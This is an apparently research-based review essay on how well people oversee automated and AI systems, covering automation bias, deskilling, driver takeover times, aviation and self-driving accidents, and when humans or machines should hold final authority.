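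Training in how AI works does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the AI behind ChatGPT) that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given ones with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

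Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Doctors were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so the trial is good evidence that the errors caused the gap. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

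A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 trained doctors who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This suggests that the doctors could do better when shown which recommendations to check. However, three other language models produced the ratings, so some doctors may simply have followed those models.

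People may also defer to any suggestion, whoever makes it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by varying only the stated source of a wrong mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

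In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that puts the difference at 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

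The label had a real but small effect. Under either label, the average teacher left about half of a three-point error in place, even with a checklist that gave the answer. The suggested mark probably mattered more than its supposed source, though confirming this would require a group who saw no suggestion. Real grading has no such checklist, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and time pressure could influence teachers in either direction.

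Their explanation for the effect is less convincing. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but they report that teachers rated the supposed human grader as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the mark they gave.

### Why a more accurate system can be harder to check

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, which makes each one easier to miss. The obvious errors also tend to disappear first, and those that remain look more like correct answers. Checking takes as long as before but catches fewer errors, so a busy person has good reason to check less often. The overseer also sees too few errors to learn what they look like. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people monitored a system less well as it became more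 reliable.

Some output is also inherently hard to verify. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a table in seconds, but may need an hour to check a diagnosis based on forty pages of notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. At the extreme, checking becomes the task Bainbridge called impossible.

None of this means that the more accurate system is worse overall. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

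undetected errors = error rate × miss rate

where the miss rate is the share of the machine's errors that the overseer fails to catch. Suppose that a system errs in 10% of cases and its overseer misses 20% of the errors. Errors then get through in 2% of cases. If a better system errs in 1% of cases and the overseer misses 60%, errors get through in only 0.6%. The overseer has become three times as likely to miss an error, yet the results have improved. For the better system to do worse, the miss rate would have to rise more than tenfold, which is impossible if it starts above 10%.

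The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the rare errors that remain are also the most serious, the better system could still do more damage. The calculation also shows that an overseer who caught 80% of the old system's errors won't necessarily catch 80% of the new one's.

### Confusion about modes

An attentive and sceptical overseer can still misunderstand what the machine is doing. Many machines have several modes, and the same input or display can mean different things in each. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which it meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent roughly four times as steep.

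Autopilots also change mode on their own, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, and the only sign may be a few letters on a display. In *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several awkward mode changes. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that the autopilot had accepted a mode they had selected, or to notice when it changed mode on its own. Some looked at the display but didn't work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do.

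In Endsley's terms, the last group had perception without comprehension. Checking more often would not have helped them, because they did not know the system well enough. The experiment was realistic, with airline pilots in a full simulator, but every pilot flew the same cockpit, so it cannot show how much less confusion a simpler autopilot would cause.

### Losing a skill

Unlike inattention, skill loss should outlast the automation, because people can start paying attention once the automation is gone but need practice to regain a lost skill. Few studies measure the same people's unaided work before and after they use automation, and even fewer take the later measurement once the automation is gone.

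The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

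A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. In this case, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with a heavier workload may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

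Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. They also point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If AI helped these doctors, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that the trials may therefore exaggerate its benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided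 work has become worse. Both explanations fit the figures, and data from centres without AI over the same months would help to decide between them.

Other doctors and ethicists questioned whether a decline would be a loss. In a letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise less at what a tool does reliably and attend to other parts of the job. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on, which is consistent with a change of habit. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials.

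In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma, so only the changes within each study can be compared, not the detection rates themselves.

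| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

After adjustment, neither Norwegian group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been real but temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days.

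The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill from using AI. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which ran from late 2021 to mid-2025, and their ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors. Altogether, the colonoscopy evidence gives some reason to worry about doctors' habits while they are using AI, but little sign so far of a lasting loss of skill.

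### Pilots' manual flying

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

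Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, did find weaker hand control among pilots with less practice. When 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, the long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. Neither study tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, and pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul flying. Both studies are therefore evidence of an association between practice and skill, but only indirect evidence that automation caused the skill to decline.

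The loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 is a common example of fading skill. The autopilot handed control to the crew after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* names skill degradation as a key factor, but the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the problem to "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". This suggests that the crew had never been taught the skill, rather than that they had lost it. Practice is the remedy in either case, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the American aviation regulator has repeatedly told airlines to maintain pilots' manual skills.

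### Skills that never form

Beginners who start with automation may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen to the second generation of plant operators. Programming is a good place to test this because AI can now do much of the work that programmers used to learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what people overseeing AI-written code most need to do. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

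The random assignment makes this good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in that session. Whether the gap would last through months of work is unknown. How the programmers used the AI also seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain ideas did much better on the test than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

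*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last phase, but people who are struggling are also more likely to ask. Measuring starting ability in the first phase helps account for this, but it cannot show who would have had trouble with the later puzzles.

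*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the wider set of learning experiments and reports that AI often improves immediate results while later unaided ability stays flat or falls. The outcome depends heavily on how the help is designed. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because nobody has measured that. Experiments test learning only in small groups, and companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't include tests of what those people have learned.

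Competition records make it possible to study more people for longer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that enforces no limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. On the website, a programmer who uses AI to practise and one who uses it to avoid practising can produce equally good work. The results are consistent with the supervised qualifying rounds admitting the first and excluding the second. But the programmers chose how to use AI, and those who used it to avoid practising may have been less committed before it arrived.

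## How long does a person need to take back control?

An overseer can regain attention and understanding if they have enough time. Pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes, while drivers may have only seconds. Most measurements of takeovers come from driving research, which deals mainly with two levels of automation on a scale from the engineering society SAE. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. In a Level 3 car, the driver may do something else, such as read, but must take over when the car signals.

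### From the warning to control

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice it, interpret it, look back at the road, choose an action, carry it out and steady the car, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level* (2026). Drivers usually have their hands ready to steer well before they understand the traffic.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured this gap in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while some drivers played Tetris on a tablet. The car then showed a red symbol and sounded a warning. The table gives the time by which 90% of the Tetris players had taken each step.

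| Step | Time after the warning |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First glance at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car travels over 130 metres in the four seconds or more between the last two steps. Some drivers probably steered that far without having checked what was behind them. But a glance is only a rough sign of understanding. When a hazard appeared just after the warning, drivers who had been using automation braked as promptly as those who had been driving by hand all along.

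Drivers get their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic, because grasping the wheel is a practised movement that is much the same whatever is happening outside. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another. Understanding the traffic takes several looks in different directions, and judging speed takes longer because drivers can do it only by watching how positions change.

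Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people traffic clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to rebuild the scene by placing cars on a plan. Participants placed the cars more accurately as clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, with no improvement beyond that, but their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. They only had to watch, so a driver who must also put down a tablet could need longer, but a driver rarely needs to know the speed of every car nearby. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

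### Measured takeover times

Most studies report takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, which averaged 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

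The average times to take back control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment where drivers were slow mainly because they had a 60-second countdown. EE World describes a similar finding by Eriksson and Stanton, whose drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is the best evidence of what causes a delay:

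| Condition | Added to the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning visible only, instead of a sound or vibration | 1.41 seconds* |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 seconds* |
| First takeover, instead of the second | 1.00 second |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds* |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds |

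*Based on five or fewer studies.

Age made no consistent difference to takeover time. People are slower the first time they take over, but the overall mean includes many repeat takeovers, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. An owner who has not had to take over in months will probably be slower than these participants.

An average is a poor basis for choosing a warning time, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Earlier, smaller reviews suggested that under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seemed adequate, but Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure. They point out that an accident may involve someone slower than 99.999% of drivers, such as a person who has fallen asleep, and that an experiment with twenty volunteers will not include such a driver.

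Nearly all these studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers and calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. The drivers were testing self-driving cars and were supposed to be watching the road, so the average is little help in estimating how long someone reading a book would need.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter times went with sharper braking and steering, more movement within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, since emergencies both speed up reactions and make crashes more likely. The two meta-analyses also disagree about traffic and urgency. The later one found that traffic shortens takeover time and that urgent requests lengthen it, while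 Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both. Their result on traffic deserves more weight because it comes partly from comparisons within the same experiment.

All this assumes that the car gives a warning. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation stopped without warning. Drivers took longer to take over and left their lane more often after doing a visual task on a screen near the gear lever than after only watching the road.

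Giving everyone a very long warning is not a complete answer. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should set the warning time for each takeover:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would allow more time if, for example, the driver was holding a phone in heavy traffic. This is sensible in principle, but the car would have to predict how an individual driver would behave, and Liang and colleagues say the approach needs further research.

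### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

The car must keep driving while it signals the driver to take over. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds and normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must signal early enough to come to a standstill before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must signal as soon as it detects the problem.

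Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time. Most of the Tetris players needed slightly less than that to switch off the automation, but 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer. Kuehn and colleagues programmed their car to stop after 10 seconds, and some drivers had still not taken over by then.

A driver who is slow to respond is not necessarily in danger, because the car keeps driving and then brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes at least another 9 seconds, during which the driver can still take over. If the driver never responds, the car will probably stop with its hazard lights on, possibly in a motorway lane. That is a risk, but a much smaller one than a car travelling at full speed with nobody in control.

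The rule gives less protection against a driver who takes over too soon. The car must make sure that the driver is holding the steering wheel when the system switches off, but it does not have to check whether the driver has understood the traffic. After a severe failure, the car may also start to stop immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds, and it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

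The regulation is also meant to keep the driver able to respond. The car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it hasn't detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning and then request a takeover within 15 seconds. The request stops films and games on the car's own screens but not on a phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device was one of the largest causes of delay.

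According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, not including the United States or China. Few carmakers have built systems under it. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval in December 2021 and later raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h, but left the feature out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, each for limited stretches of road. Most systems on sale are still Level 2, which never allows drivers to stop watching the road.

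### Three accidents

Extra time helps only if the person can use it. Official investigations of three well-known cases found that people lacked other things they needed to intervene.

The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes to understand what was happening and regain control. According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau BEA, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors at about 35,000 feet and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. They could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its usual attitude and engine power, but the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

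The speed readings recovered within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. The warnings no longer made sense alongside the crew's actions, and all 228 people on board died. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, so a crew that understood the failure could survive it.

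In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

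The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent needless braking, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, too late for any driver to respond. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, looked up about a second before the impact and touched the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing cause. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, who had to watch for hours for something that almost never happened.

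**Knowledge and means on the Boeing 737 MAX.** The pilots in both crashes were attentive and flying by hand. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor made the MCAS software repeatedly push the nose down. The Indonesian investigators' final report says the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. Neither pilot used the cutout switches that disconnect the motor causing these movements. The day before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and reached their destination.

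After that accident, Boeing told airlines about the fault and the switches. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the pilots knew about the switches and used them to disconnect the motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand, but at their high speed the force of the air made it too stiff to move. They reconnected the motor, and the software pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB, which took part in the Ethiopian inquiry, argued that the crew's handling also contributed, including leaving engine power so high that the aircraft kept accelerating.

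Takeover time played a part here too. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within 4 seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

### Authority when there is no time for a person

Designers have to decide in advance whether the machine may act alone when only a second or two is left. The Tempe crash is a strong argument for allowing it. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking active, and the car avoided the collision in 17. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to brake by itself, as hard as necessary, if moderate braking can no longer prevent a collision. Kuehn and colleagues recommend keeping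 such help available after a takeover, because some drivers in their study crashed or nearly crashed once they were in control.

Aviation usually leaves the final action to people. Pilots are expected to start responding within 5 seconds when the collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. Inagaki notes that the system sometimes gives unnecessary commands, so pilots may ignore one if they are sure it is wrong. Ignoring a command can be deadly, as it was over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The system told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own system commanded, and the collision killed 71 people.

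In some combat aircraft, the computer warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does not react, flies the aircraft away from the ground itself. Inagaki suggests that airliners could use more automation of this kind. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground warning but forgot that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the computer could have retracted them, because a pilot has no sensible reason to use full power and speed brakes together.

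Inagaki's most careful argument concerns an engine failure during takeoff. Below a speed called V1, the pilots should stop, and above it they should continue the takeoff and make an emergency landing. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge the situation, decide and begin to brake. Inagaki built a probability model in which the alert may be false, the pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate, and a wrong or late decision leads to a loss. He then compared the expected loss when the pilot is in charge with the expected loss when the computer is.

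Neither the pilot nor the computer was the best choice at every speed. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, since there is time to recognise a false alert and a slightly late stop does little harm. Close to V1, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because a late stop could take the aircraft off the end of the runway. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. The computer should have authority when the likely harm from a late human decision exceeds the likely harm from acting on a false alert.

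Inagaki also considered keeping the pilot in charge but giving them less to interpret, with a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with this display than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. The model supports the principle persuasively, but its result depends on how often alerts are false, how often pilots hesitate and how much harm each mistake does. Designers know these numbers only roughly for rare emergencies.

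MCAS is a counterexample because it acted without the pilots' approval and was wrong. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, but MCAS relied on one sensor and could repeat its mistake indefinitely. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Automatic braking in cars is easier to justify for similar reasons. It acts briefly, and a needless stop is usually much less harmful than the collision it is meant to prevent.

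A person may also want control while the machine is working well. Merat and Louw ask whether a car should hand over to an impaired driver who demands it, and they suggest giving people less authority to take over after long periods of automation. Regulation 157, by contrast, lets the driver override the system at any time. Reducing that authority would prevent some bad takeovers, but it would also leave the driver unable to intervene when the car makes an error it doesn't detect.

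### Removing the takeover

Designers can avoid the problem by building a car that never needs its passenger to drive. The American company Waymo runs such cars as taxis, with remote staff who can help when the cars get stuck. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

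This is a company's study of its own product, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, the difference is large enough that a moderate error in the comparison would not remove it. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Merat and Louw cite a rate of about two fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, only about five would be expected over Waymo's total distance, and a comparison based on so few crashes could easily mislead.

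The same Fortune article describes what can go wrong when nobody in the car can take over. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

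Regulation 157 gives roadworks and police vehicles as examples of unexpected events for which a Level 3 car should ask its driver to take over. A driverless car has to deal with them itself or stop somewhere safe, and these cars did neither. The average over 270 million miles cannot show how dangerous such mistakes are, because they are rare and happened on fast roads, where a wrong turn into a closure could injure a road worker as well as a passenger. For ordinary city driving, though, Waymo's record is better evidence of safety than anything yet published for cars that rely on a distracted driver to take over within ten seconds.

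## Does giving a person the last word improve decisions?

A driver may have seconds to respond, but a doctor reading a scan or a judge setting bail can usually take longer. In such work, designers often have the machine recommend a decision and let a person accept or override it. A person with a machine may do better than the same person alone but worse than the machine alone, so whether this arrangement helps depends on the comparison. Researchers call the result augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy only when it does better than either alone. Augmentation therefore doesn't show that the person adds anything to the machine's performance.

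### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Across 370 results, pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

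In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result bears directly on whether giving people the last word helps. Pairs beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did better on tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), but that estimate comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

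One of the experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people had no idea when the AI was right and switched to its answer at random, their score would fall between their own accuracy and the AI's. The 69% for hotel reviews is in that range, and switching at random in 78% of disagreements would produce it. The 90% for birds is higher than either accuracy, so people must have had some sense of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it, which fits both rows.

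These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 420 papers, in which person-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which covered almost none of the same studies.

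There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than the 71% the model scored alone, and they improved even on questions it could not solve by itself. But GPT-4o is an old model, and as models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

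### What independent judgement adds

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people still contribute something. The researchers took 2,133 written medical cases for which doctors had given 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for ranked lists on the same cases. They then combined the lists to calculate what various groups would have concluded. On each list, a diagnosis scored one divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the highest total became the group's answer.

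Groups that combined doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a single doctor improved every model, although most of the models were better than the average doctor.

Combining doctors and models helps because they make different errors. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual doctor still listed it in 30–38% of cases. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, they are also less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on the right one. Suppose two doctors and a model, all with equal weight, rank pneumonia, heart failure and pleurisy first, respectively, and all rank a blood clot in the lung second. If a first place scores 1 and a second place scores 0.5, the clot scores 1.5 and the others score 1 each, so the clot becomes the group's diagnosis even though nobody ranked it first.

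However, nobody in this study had the last word. The doctors never saw the models' answers, and a formula combined the lists. The study therefore supports asking people for their judgment more strongly than it supports letting them overrule the machine. Zöller and colleagues add that their cases may have excluded very common and straightforward ones, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real clinic. Adding a doctor also helped the best model least, which suggests that the gain has shrunk as models have improved.

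It shrinks further if everyone finds the same cases hard. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If they had made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right 75.6% of the time. Actual majority votes were right only 70.5% of the time because people tended to make the same mistakes.

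A person's and a model's judgments can also stop being independent when one sees the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a language model and a doctor diagnosed the same patients. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals count shared errors before they adopt a model. If doctors err in 9.5% of cases and the model errs independently in 7.5%, both should err in about 0.7%. A hospital that finds 1.5% has about twice as many shared errors as it would expect from independent judgments.

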